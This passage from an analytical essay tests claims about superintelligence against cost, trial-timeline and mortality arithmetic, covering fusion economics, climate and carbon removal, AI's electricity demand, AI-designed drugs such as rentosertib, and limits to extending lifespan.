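Small units also tend to get cheaper faster with each doubling. A panel factory can change its process and measure the result within days, and a bad batch costs little. The builders of a large power station may wait ten years to learn whether a design change worked, and by then many have moved to other jobs. They also have to fit each station to the local ground, cooling water and rules. South Korea kept its reactor costs under control partly by building the same design repeatedly with the same firms, which is as close as a large plant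 can easily come to factory production.

Even solar doesn't get cheaper every year. Lazard found that American wind and solar costs rose again in 2026 because of interest rates, tariffs and supply problems. It also found that tariffs on Chinese battery cells reversed an earlier fall in storage costs.

### What could superintelligence change?

A superintelligence could cut the cost of designing a fusion plant and could probably simplify the design, perhaps by using fewer parts or more parts that a factory can make. It could also write the safety analyses and the thousands of pages that go with them, though officials would still have to review them and hear objections. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors, so licensing may be a smaller obstacle for fusion than it has been for fission.

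Robots directed by AI could also build faster and make fewer mistakes. Shortening construction from eight years to three would save about $17 per megawatt-hour on the $6,000 plant in interest alone.

Suppose that design, licensing, supervision and site labour account for 60% of that plant's cost, and that AI and robots do all of that work for nothing. The owners would still pay $2,400 per kilowatt for steel, superconductors, turbines, land and a grid connection. Repaying that would cost $27 per megawatt-hour, and running costs would add $30. At $57 per megawatt-hour, fusion electricity would be cheap enough to compete with wind and solar at today's prices, but still far from free.

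Optimists reply that this calculation ignores how far construction costs could fall. Turbines and steel are expensive largely because people make them, build the factories and mine the ore. If robots did all of that work, as in Sam Altman's picture of robots running mines and factories, each of those costs would fall. Optimists also argue that robots could avoid a problem behind fission's poor record: human crews disperse after each project and take their experience with them, whereas every robot crew could start with the lessons of all the others. China has built reactors for a fraction of what Vogtle cost, so high costs are not inevitable. At $3,000 per kilowatt and 8% interest, repaying the construction cost takes only $34 per megawatt-hour.

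This argument is reasonable as a claim about what could eventually happen, but the same robots would also make solar panels, batteries and wind turbines cheaper. Fusion would gain ground only if labour makes up a larger share of its cost than of its rivals' costs. That may well be true, since so much of a large plant's cost is incurred on site. Fusion also needs much less land, which would matter more as energy use grew.

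Fusion plants could become harder to finance. If AI made the whole economy grow very fast, investors would have many other profitable uses for their money and would demand higher interest. This raises costs most for large plants that take years to build. In Lazard's figures, raising the cost of capital from 4.2% to 10% increases the average cost of nuclear power from $130 to $291 per megawatt-hour, but that of solar only from $53 to $83. A superintelligence might offset some of this increase by making construction more predictable, because lenders charge more for projects that often go wrong.

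Households also pay for the wires that deliver their electricity, which account for roughly 40% of the price in the United States. At that share, halving the cost of generation would cut the bill by about 30%.

### Is the climate waiting for an invention?

Altman has listed fixing the climate among the things he expects superintelligence to achieve. Emissions persist partly because some of the technology needed to cut them doesn't exist yet or is too expensive, and partly because people are slow to install the technology that already works.

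The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, regards most of the near-term problem as slow installation. IEA director Fatih Birol wrote in the foreword to *World Energy Outlook* (2025) that the options for cutting emissions substantially are "well understood and, in many cases, cost effective". These include solar and wind farms, electric cars, heat pumps and insulation. More electricians, quicker permits and new power lines would help more than a better theory of any of these options.

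Inventions matter more for the later emissions cuts. In 2023 the IEA estimated that about 35% of the reductions needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies not yet on the market. Possible solutions for steel, cement, aviation and long-term energy storage work in a laboratory or a pilot plant but cost too much. AI could make a large difference here, though each solution would still have to go from prototype to thousands of factories.

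The 2026 *World Energy Outlook* found that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. The world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, as Evans (2026) reported in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*. Warming could still return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after peaking at 1.7°C and staying above 1.5°C for decades.

Fusion would arrive late to help stabilize the climate. Supplying a third of the world's expected 2030 electricity demand would take about 1,350 fusion plants of 1,000 megawatts each. Even if the first commercial plant opened in the early 2030s and worked, opening the rest at one a week would take 26 years. In a model of the European grid described by MIT, fusion only grows alongside rising demand between 2035 and 2050. It replaces other sources mainly between 2050 and 2070, when the wind and solar farms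 built before 2040 wear out. By then, most of the emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C should already have happened. According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, this delay makes hype about fusion dangerous, because the hype encourages a false hope that one technology will spare people the work of using those they already have.

### How much could AI save, and how much will it use?

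The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing uses of AI could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if companies and households adopted them widely. These uses include finding methane leaks in satellite images, choosing better routes for lorries, and adjusting a building's heating and cooling, which saves around 10% of the energy those systems use. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that this reduction is about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, and "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

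The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring, so it is of little use for judging superintelligence. But it also assumes a level of adoption that the IEA saw no momentum towards in 2025. Without that adoption, the effect "could be marginal". Side effects could also cancel out some of the savings, for example if self-driving cars drew people away from trains.

A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's consumers use. It also estimated that faster economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in the same year, which might roughly cancel out the savings. The agency's survey of energy companies found that the largest barrier to using more AI was a lack of digital skills. Better AI might partly remove that barrier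 by being easier to use.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Supplying that much would take about 120 large fusion plants. The electricity used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but people keep finding more demanding tasks. Making a video or running an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as producing a simple text answer. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025.

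The IEA expects emissions from data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, a quarter of the 1,400 million tonnes that AI could help avoid. On these figures, AI's electricity use is a small part of the climate problem, although it can raise electricity prices near large data centres. The emissions are more certain than the savings, because companies are already building the data centres. A world that ran vast numbers of superintelligent systems could use much more electricity than the IEA expects.

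The same report describes how the AI industry has also run into physical bottlenecks, even though it includes some of the richest companies in the world and has the best AI available. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and exceeded supply, so companies have to wait for them. Developers wait so long for grid connections that some are building their own gas-fired power stations for American data centres.

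### The energy needed to remove carbon

Cooling the planet, rather than just stopping further warming, would require removing carbon dioxide from the air. In the net-zero scenario of the IEA's 2025 outlook, warming peaks at about 1.65°C around 2050 and then declines slowly, largely because of such removal. Trees can do some of it, but they need land and can burn. Machines that filter the gas out of the air need a lot of energy.

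Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum of 120 kilowatt-hours for separating a tonne of it by any method. Current machines use roughly 2,000, mostly as heat, so a superintelligence could cut their energy use by a factor of about 16 at most.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. If removing a trillion tonnes cools it by the same amount, then once emissions have reached net zero, bringing warming down from 1.7°C to 1.5°C would mean removing about 440 billion tonnes. Today's machines would need 880,000 terawatt-hours to do that, about 28 years of the world's electricity. The thermodynamic minimum is less than two years' worth.

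Invention could help here, and so could cheap fusion, which could supply the heat directly. Removing the carbon dioxide over 50 years would take about 2,200 large fusion plants if the machines got no better. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the energy alone would cost about $1.8 trillion a year. Operators would also have to bury nearly nine billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about twice the weight of the oil the world now pumps annually.

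## Could AI cure most diseases within a decade?

AI could plausibly help produce treatments for many more diseases by 2036. Curing most diseases by then would also require clinical trials to run much faster, because nearly every new treatment has to pass them before doctors can use it.

### From target to approved drug

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein they think drives the disease. They search for a molecule that binds to it, then alter the molecule until it is potent, reaches the right organ and does not poison cells or animals. If it passes these preclinical tests, they can try it in people.

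The whole process of developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years on average, according to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10 to 15 years, and a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part alone.

In the table below, the size and length of each phase come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and the average cost of a trial comes from Santoro (2026). The pass rates cover 2011 to 2020 and come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group.

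| Stage | People | Length | Average cost | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | $4 million | 52% |
| Phase 2: first signs of effect | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | $13 million | 29% |
| Phase 3: benefit in large groups | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | $20 million, often far more | 58% |
| Review by the FDA | None | About a year | | 91% |

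Multiplying the four pass rates gives about 8%, so roughly one in thirteen drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug has any effect on the disease.

If each trial were of typical length and the next one began immediately, the three phases and the review would take about five years. Much of the rest of the 8.3 years passes between trials or before they start, while companies analyse results, raise money and sign up hospitals.

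Estimates of the full cost of developing one approved drug range from $879 million to $2.6 billion. The drug's own trials are only a small part of this. The estimates also include spending on drugs that failed and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

### Faster discovery or better odds?

Suppose a drug takes 13 years to develop, including five for discovery and preclinical work. If AI cut those five years to zero, the drug would still need eight years of trials and review, so the speed-up would be 13/8, or about 1.6. Amdahl's law applies here again, and better drug design cannot raise that figure unless the trials change too.

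Doubling the success rate would produce about 158 approved drugs from every 1,000 candidates entering phase 1, instead of 79, though no single drug would arrive sooner. Patients may still gain more from a higher success rate than from faster discovery, because they are waiting for the first drug that works.

For example, suppose researchers develop ten drugs for a disease at the same time, and start on another ten only if all ten fail. With a success rate of 7.9% per drug, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.921^10, or 56%. With a success rate of 15.8%, it is 82%. The average wait for a working drug is the time each round of ten takes, divided by this chance.

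| Success rate per drug | Discovery takes 5 years | Discovery takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 23 years | 14 years |
| 15.8% | 16 years | 10 years |

The calculation assumes that the ten drugs succeed or fail independently. If they all act on the same wrong target, they will all fail, and the wait will be much longer.

Doubling the success rate would require cutting the failure rate by only a fifth at every stage, for instance from 71% to 57% in phase 2. Szalay, writing for the OECD, calculates that a cut of this size at each step of the discovery process would also halve the total cost of a project.

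### AlphaFold and its successors

AI has so far helped most with finding and designing drug molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its shape largely determines what can bind to it. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure partly by comparing the protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch when it folds. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades, and by 2022 it had published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

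A protein's shape doesn't show which molecule will bind to it. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Demis Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021, then built a system called IsoDDE that also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. In February 2026 the company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test.

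In a test on structures unlike any in the training data, IsoDDE placed the small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was narrower on more familiar structures. IsoDDE could also find "cryptic" pockets, where a drug might bind but which are hidden when the protein is on its own. Finding them could let chemists target proteins they had given up on. Chemists would still have a lot to test, because IsoDDE is wrong about half the time on unfamiliar proteins.

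In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, but Isomorphic Labs had not announced a trial in people by late November 2026. When it raised $5 billion that month, the company announced positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease and said it was still "setting the stage for clinical entry" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It did not publish the data, name its first candidate or give a date for the first dose.

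### Rentosertib

The most closely watched AI-designed drug is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

The company took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical safety tests, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Santoro puts the cost of this stage at roughly $2.6 million and says such work traditionally took four to six years. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

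In a phase 2a trial, doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day. It fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 patients on placebo (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

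Existing drugs slow the loss of lung capacity but rarely reverse it, so a real increase would be impressive. However, a rough calculation from those two intervals puts the drug's advantage over placebo between about −10 and 250 millilitres, a range that just includes zero. The trial was designed mainly to test safety. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo, and patients most often stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea.

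Phase 3 should settle whether the benefit is real. It will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, mainly measuring how fast lung capacity declines (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September, and the trial registry expects the main results in October 2029. All these patients are in China, though the phase 2a researchers had asked for larger trials around the world. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes plans for another small phase 2a trial, with 60 patients in the United States.

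Insilico announced the candidate in early 2021, so testing will have taken more than eight and a half years by the time the phase 3 results arrive. If the early work would otherwise have taken five years, AI has shortened the path from target to phase 3 results from nearly 14 years to about 10. That is a speed-up of about 1.3 times, and the drug may still fail.

### How often do AI-designed drugs succeed?

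The best-known figures come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1 trials by the end of 2023, a rate of 80–90%, compared with a historical 40–65%. In phase 2 the rate was only about 40%, which the analysts considered normal for the industry.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase 2 trials mainly test whether blocking or activating the molecule's target helps patients. AI seems to have improved the molecules without yet improving the choice of targets.

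Even the phase 1 advantage may be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI companies have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The phase 2 figure comes from only about ten drugs, four of which succeeded. That is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so we can't tell from this whether AI-designed drugs do better or worse than others at this stage.

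The Boston analysts estimated that a drug's overall chance of reaching the market would rise from 5–10% to 9–18% if phase 3 went no better than usual, which would be the doubling in the worked example. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, one of the analysts, Jayanth, expects AI to improve phases 2 and 3 as well by helping researchers find and check targets.

The results since then have been mixed. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a review in a leading journal, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial. Recursion, another prominent company, dropped its leading drug candidate in 2025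 when early signs of benefit did not last. Most drugs fail, though, so a few failures are weak evidence against AI.

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closest, with a decision due in early 2027. In its two main trials, around 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the drug's target was already known. Their head of research has said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

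All of these records reflect old AI. A drug in phase 3 today began with software from about 2020, which could do far less than the models of 2026. Trial results will always lag years behind the technology, so the 40% pass rate is a poor forecast of what a superintelligence could achieve.

### How fast could laboratory research go?

Choosing better targets requires a better understanding of disease, which depends on ordinary laboratory research. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much general-purpose AI could speed up this research, using 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either less than threefold or very large. They used the smaller ones to estimate that AI available in 2025 could make both thinking and laboratory work about twice as fast. They used the very large ones to estimate that future AI might make thinking 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as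 fast.

They then applied these figures to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of experiments. Biological processes that nobody could speed up, such as cell growth, took three of those 12 months.

| AI used | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 1 |
| AI of 2025 | 12 months | 7.5 months | 19.5 months | 1.8 |
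| Future AI, thinking only | 0.2 months | 12 months | 12.2 months | 3 |
| Future AI, both | 0.2 months | 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 10 |

In the last row, waiting for biological processes takes up 83% of the time. If the project had six months of unavoidable waiting instead of three, the speed-up would fall from 10 times to about 5.6 times.

The larger estimates depend on favourable cases. In one protein engineering project, automation cut the time from 6–12 months to 6 months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought that better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two. The actual speed-up was at most twofold, compared with a projected 15-fold or more.

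Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the estimates against projects they had led. Those projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on thinking, writing and administration. Seven of the eight thought the estimates were too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought the same about forming hypotheses. So did all seven who answered the question on designing experiments. The researchers found large gains more plausible for paperwork, such as ethics applications and writing up results.

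All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, and six called it a major or crucial one. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time". Another noted that an experiment testing for an effect three months after a treatment has to last three months.

Eight people are too few to settle the question, and they gave their opinions before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their doubts about hypotheses now seem less justified than their doubts about experiments. The estimates may also be too low because Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that simulations could replace experiments altogether.

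Their tenfold speed-up also applies to a research project, not to the whole development of a drug. If it cut the first five years of the drug's 13-year development to six months, the drug would still take eight and a half years, which is only about 1.5 times faster overall.

### Choosing better targets

Optimists expect AI to raise the success rate by picking targets that really cause disease. Human genetics shows that this can work. In 2024, Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic evidence linked the target to the disease. For example, people born with a faulty copy of a gene called PCSK9 have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Researchers concluded that blocking the protein should be safe and useful, and they were right. Even so, the first drugs were approved about nine years after the key genetic study in 2006.

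AI could search genetic databases for many more such cases, but for many diseases the data are poor. The biotech writer Derek Lowe, whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, says of existing data on cells that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up". AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes that no physicist could calculate from first principles, so Santoro overstates the problem in arguing that a model can learn chemistry because its rules are known, but can't learn the rules of a disease that nobody understands. But AlphaFold needed 170,000 measured examples, and researchers have nothing comparable for the causes of Alzheimer's disease.

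More drug candidates won't help much if they are no better than today's. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares clinical trials to a slow toll booth where Ferraris queue alongside old Toyotas. At $13 million each, 1,000 extra phase 2 trials would cost $13 billion and need perhaps 200,000 patients.

### Could trials be much shorter?

A surrogate measure is a quick test that stands in for the result patients care about. Since the 1990s, regulators have approved HIV drugs based on whether they reduce the virus in the blood, which shows within weeks or months, rather than waiting to see whether they prevent deaths. Equally reliable surrogates could shorten trials by years for many other diseases.

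Some surrogates, the measurements that trials use in place of outcomes such as survival, have been disastrously misleading. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large American trial compared two of the drugs with placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. An AI could combine hundreds of measurements into a better surrogate and test it on data from old trials. It would still need long trials to check that when a new kind of drug improved the surrogate, it also improved survival.

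Simulated patients could also make trials smaller. A model uses each patient's medical history to predict how they would have fared without the drug, and researchers compare this prediction with what happened. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is r, the number of patients needed for the same precision falls by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.5 would cut the rentosertib trial from 320 patients to 240, but each patient would still take the pill for a year.

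Replacing patients altogether would require a simulation that correctly predicts the effects of a drug nobody has taken. Such a simulation is physically possible, and a superintelligence might eventually build one. But regulators could learn to trust it only by comparing its predictions with the results of many real trials.

Recruiting patients faster would be an easier way to save time. The rentosertib trial will take 37 months from first dose to main results, although each patient takes part for only 12. If doctors could enrol everyone within two months and analyse the data in another two, the results would arrive in January 2028 instead of October 2029. AI could help by finding suitable patients in hospital records, but Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor interviewed by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that it will. He expects AI to be used for statistics and paperwork, leaving companies to do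 the slow work of opening hundreds of trial sites and negotiating with them.

Adaptive trials change as the results come in, for example by dropping treatments that don't work. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at once on hospital patients. It began in March 2020, and by June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial was fast because hospitals used a simple common protocol, patients were plentiful, and it measured deaths within 28 days. This speed would be impossible for a disease that takes years to progress.

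### Approvals as fast as COVID-19 vaccines

Pfizer and BioNTech took 11 months to get a COVID-19 vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, published in January 2020, to emergency authorisation in the United States. Companies overlapped phases that they normally run in sequence, and governments paid for doses or promised to buy them before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Governments and companies could do this again for other diseases, but it is expensive because much of the money goes on products that fail.

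Other advantages would be harder to repeat. Researchers had already spent years studying mRNA vaccines and the spike protein of related coronaviruses, so most of the discovery work was done before the 11 months began. The virus was also spreading fast. The phase 3 trial had about 43,000 participants and produced its result once 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or ten times as long.

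Trials take up most of the 7 to 8 years that Amodei gives for the regulatory pipeline, and official review takes less. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. This saves less than one of the 13 years, which makes the whole process about 1.07 times as fast.

Changing what regulators require would save more time. For example, they could approve drugs after phase 1 and leave the study of benefits until later. Only about 17% (0.29 × 0.58) of the drugs that enter phase 2 pass phase 3. If AI didn't improve those odds, about five in six of the drugs approved this way would lack proof that they worked, and some would be harmful. Japan has allowed conditional approval of regenerative medicines since 2014, and by 2024 two of the early products had left the market after follow-up failed to confirm their benefits.

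Better AI strengthens the case for reform, because an extra trial is less useful when predictions are more accurate. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate to 90%, waiting years for confirmation would cause many more deaths than it does now. Regulators would need to see a success rate like that in practice before relying on it, so the first AI-designed drugs would probably have to go through trials much like today's.

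At today's pace, trials and review take about eight years, so a drug that AI finished designing at the start of 2027 would reach patients in about 2035. Halving that time would get the drug to patients in 2031 and leave time for a second attempt using lessons from the first. Most of what AI could do for patients by 2036 therefore depends on drugs that enter trials in the next few years.

### Why "all disease" is harder than "many diseases"

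Doctors recognise roughly 10,000 diseases, most of them rare, and the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. One new drug for each disease within a decade would require 1,000 approvals a year, twenty times the present rate. The number of drugs needed could be lower because some treat several diseases, or higher because many diseases need more than one. A rare disease may also have too few patients for an ordinary trial.

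Regulators could get around this by approving a method instead of each drug. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used a gene-editing drug to treat a baby with a rare metabolic disorder. Researchers had made the drug for that child in about six months. Many rare diseases come from a single faulty gene, so the same method might work for others if researchers change the part of the drug that directs it to the gene. The FDA has since outlined a way to approve such treatments. For now, the method works best in the liver, because getting gene editors into most other organs is difficult.

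**Infections** are the most promising group. They have an identifiable cause, a bacterium or virus, that differs enough from human cells for a drug to attack it without harming the patient. Pills introduced since 2014 cure more than 95% of the people who take them for hepatitis C, within about three months. Trials of such drugs also produce clear results quickly, because a blood test shows whether the virus is gone.

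About 50 million people still had hepatitis C in 2022, and some 240,000 died of it that year. The first of the new pills cost $84,000 per course in the United States. Cheap generic versions now exist, but most people with the disease don't know they have it. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year even though antibiotics cure most cases. Wellcome notes that research on many infectious diseases has trouble getting funding because the drugs can't be sold at high prices. AI would make such research cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay for the trials and the clinics.

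**Cancers** are many diseases, which arise from the patient's own cells and evolve. A tumour one centimetre across contains up to a billion cells. If one cell in ten million happens to resist a drug, about 100 cells survive and the tumour grows back. If a second drug works in a different way and resistance to it is equally rare, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both, so the combination will probably kill the whole tumour. Doctors already cure most testicular cancers and childhood leukaemias with drug combinations. In other cancers, a single change can protect a cell against several drugs, or the drugs are too toxic to give together.

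AI could help find combinations of treatments suited to each tumour. Moderna and Merck already use an algorithm to choose targets from the mutations in a patient's tumour, then make a personal vaccine against them. In 2026 they announced that the vaccine, given with an existing drug, had delayed the return of melanoma, a skin cancer, in a phase 3 trial. This is a success for AI in medicine, although the algorithm only selects the targets, and people designed the treatment.

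Amodei's forecast of a 95% fall in cancer deaths is far more ambitious. The American death rate from cancer fell by about 34% between 1991 and 2022, or 1.3% a year. A 95% fall in ten years would require a fall of 26% a year. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that trials of cancer drugs take an average of 10.8 years across the three phases, and that fewer than 5% of the drugs pass all three. Preventing 95% of new cases would be harder still, because healthy people would have to take the treatment, and researchers would have to follow them for years to show that it was safe and effective.

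Alzheimer's disease presents most of these difficulties. Researchers still disagree about what causes it, and mice don't naturally get it. For decades, many companies pursued the same idea, that clumps of a protein called amyloid drive the disease, so their failures were not independent. Lecanemab, a drug that removes amyloid, later slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months, which suggests that amyloid matters but is only part of the problem.

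The clumps start to form 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear, and drugs are unlikely to bring back dead brain cells, so the best hope is to treat people who are still well. One such trial gave an anti-amyloid drug or a placebo to nearly 1,200 people with amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. It began enrolling in 2014 and treated each participant for about four and a half years, and the results in 2023 showed that the drug had not helped. With new blood tests and AI, researchers could recruit much faster. But even if a trial with the same treatment period enrolled everyone at the start of 2027, it would end in the middle of 2031, and a second such trial that built on its results would finish in 2036, the year of Amodei's deadline.

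## Could AI greatly lengthen human life?

The largest claims about lifespan depend on slowing or reversing ageing, not just curing diseases. Amodei's forecast of a doubled lifespan, to about 150 years, follows from his claim that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into a decade. At Davos in January 2025 he called such a doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

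Kurzweil has given more than one date for longevity escape velocity, the point at which people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they age. At South by Southwest in 2024, he said that "diligent" people would reach it by 2029. Ynetnews more recently gave his date as around 2032. In 2009, he predicted that technology could return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which did not happen.

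A person's risk of dying rises with age, while medical progress lowers the risk at any given age. In *Escape Velocity*, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey (2004) defined escape velocity more exactly as the rate of progress at which these two effects cancel out. He put this rate at a fall in death rates of about 10% a year at every age, sustained indefinitely.

### The arithmetic of mortality

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of death rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. It doubles about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. At age x, the yearly risk is approximately

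m(x) = α × e^(βx)

where α sets the overall level of risk and β is the rate of ageing. For American men in the 2010s, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives α as 0.000058 and β as 0.085. The risk then doubles every 8.2 years (ln 2 / 0.085), from about 1% a year at 60 to about 5% at 80. The formula fits best from the age of 40. Beyond 80 the risk may rise more slowly, though some of that slowdown may come from errors in the records.

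Suppose a medical advance halves the risk of death at every age. A man of 68 now faces the risk that a man of 60 faced before, so he has gained about eight years. A second halving adds only another eight.

| Change, from birth | Life expectancy by the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Death risk halved at every age | 87 |
| Death risk cut by 90% at every age | 106 |
| Death risk cut by 99.8% at every age | About 150 |
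| Rate of ageing halved | 142 |

Eliminating cancer therefore adds less than most people would guess. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, calculated that eliminating it would raise German life expectancy at birth by 3.25 years. He cites estimates of 3.6 to 4.1 years for the Netherlands and 2 to 3 years for the United States. Cancer causes about a quarter of German deaths, and according to the formula, cutting the risk of death by a quarter at every age adds 3.4 years. Most people who die of cancer are old, and heart disease, dementia or an infection would kill many of them within a few years anyway.

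Curing diseases one at a time can add years or even a few decades to life, but it would not double the lifespan unless the cures removed nearly every cause of death. Slowing ageing would delay all the diseases of old age together. *Hacking Aging* notes that the rates of cancer and stroke double with age at nearly the same pace as the death rate, which suggests a shared cause. Slowing ageing might also keep people healthy in the years it adds, which present medicine does only in part. American men gained 4.5 years of life expectancy between 1990 and 2016, but spent about a quarter of the extra time in poor health.

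However, people already in middle age would gain much less than the table shows. If a man's rate of ageing halved on his 50th birthday, the formula gives him a life expectancy of 98 instead of 81. For his life expectancy to reach 150, he would have to age nearly eight times more slowly from then on. Doubling the lifespan of people now alive would therefore almost certainly require repairing the damage of ageing as well as slowing it.

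With β at 0.085 in the formula, each year of age raises the risk of death by about 9%. To reach escape velocity, medicine would have to cancel this by cutting the risk at every age by about 8% a year. A 60-year-old whose risk stayed at 1% a year would live for another century on average, but an 80-year-old whose risk stayed at 5% would live for only about 20 more years. In the first 19 years of this century, age-adjusted American death rates fell by roughly 2.4% a year for heart disease and 1.7% a year for cancer. Death rates from every cause would have to fall several times faster than that at the same time.

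### Are gains in life expectancy running out?

Amodei argues that doubling life expectancy again would continue a trend, because it rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. That trend is weak support, because much of the rise came from preventing deaths in childhood. Saving a child can add 70 years of life, while saving an 80-year-old usually adds fewer than ten. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing is a different task, but expects science to find a way to continue the trend.

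For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years per decade. In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that this trend had already ended. They studied the eight countries with the longest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains slowed in almost all of them. To show how unlikely the earlier pace was to continue, Olshansky's team calculated that 6% of Japanese women would live to 150 if it did.

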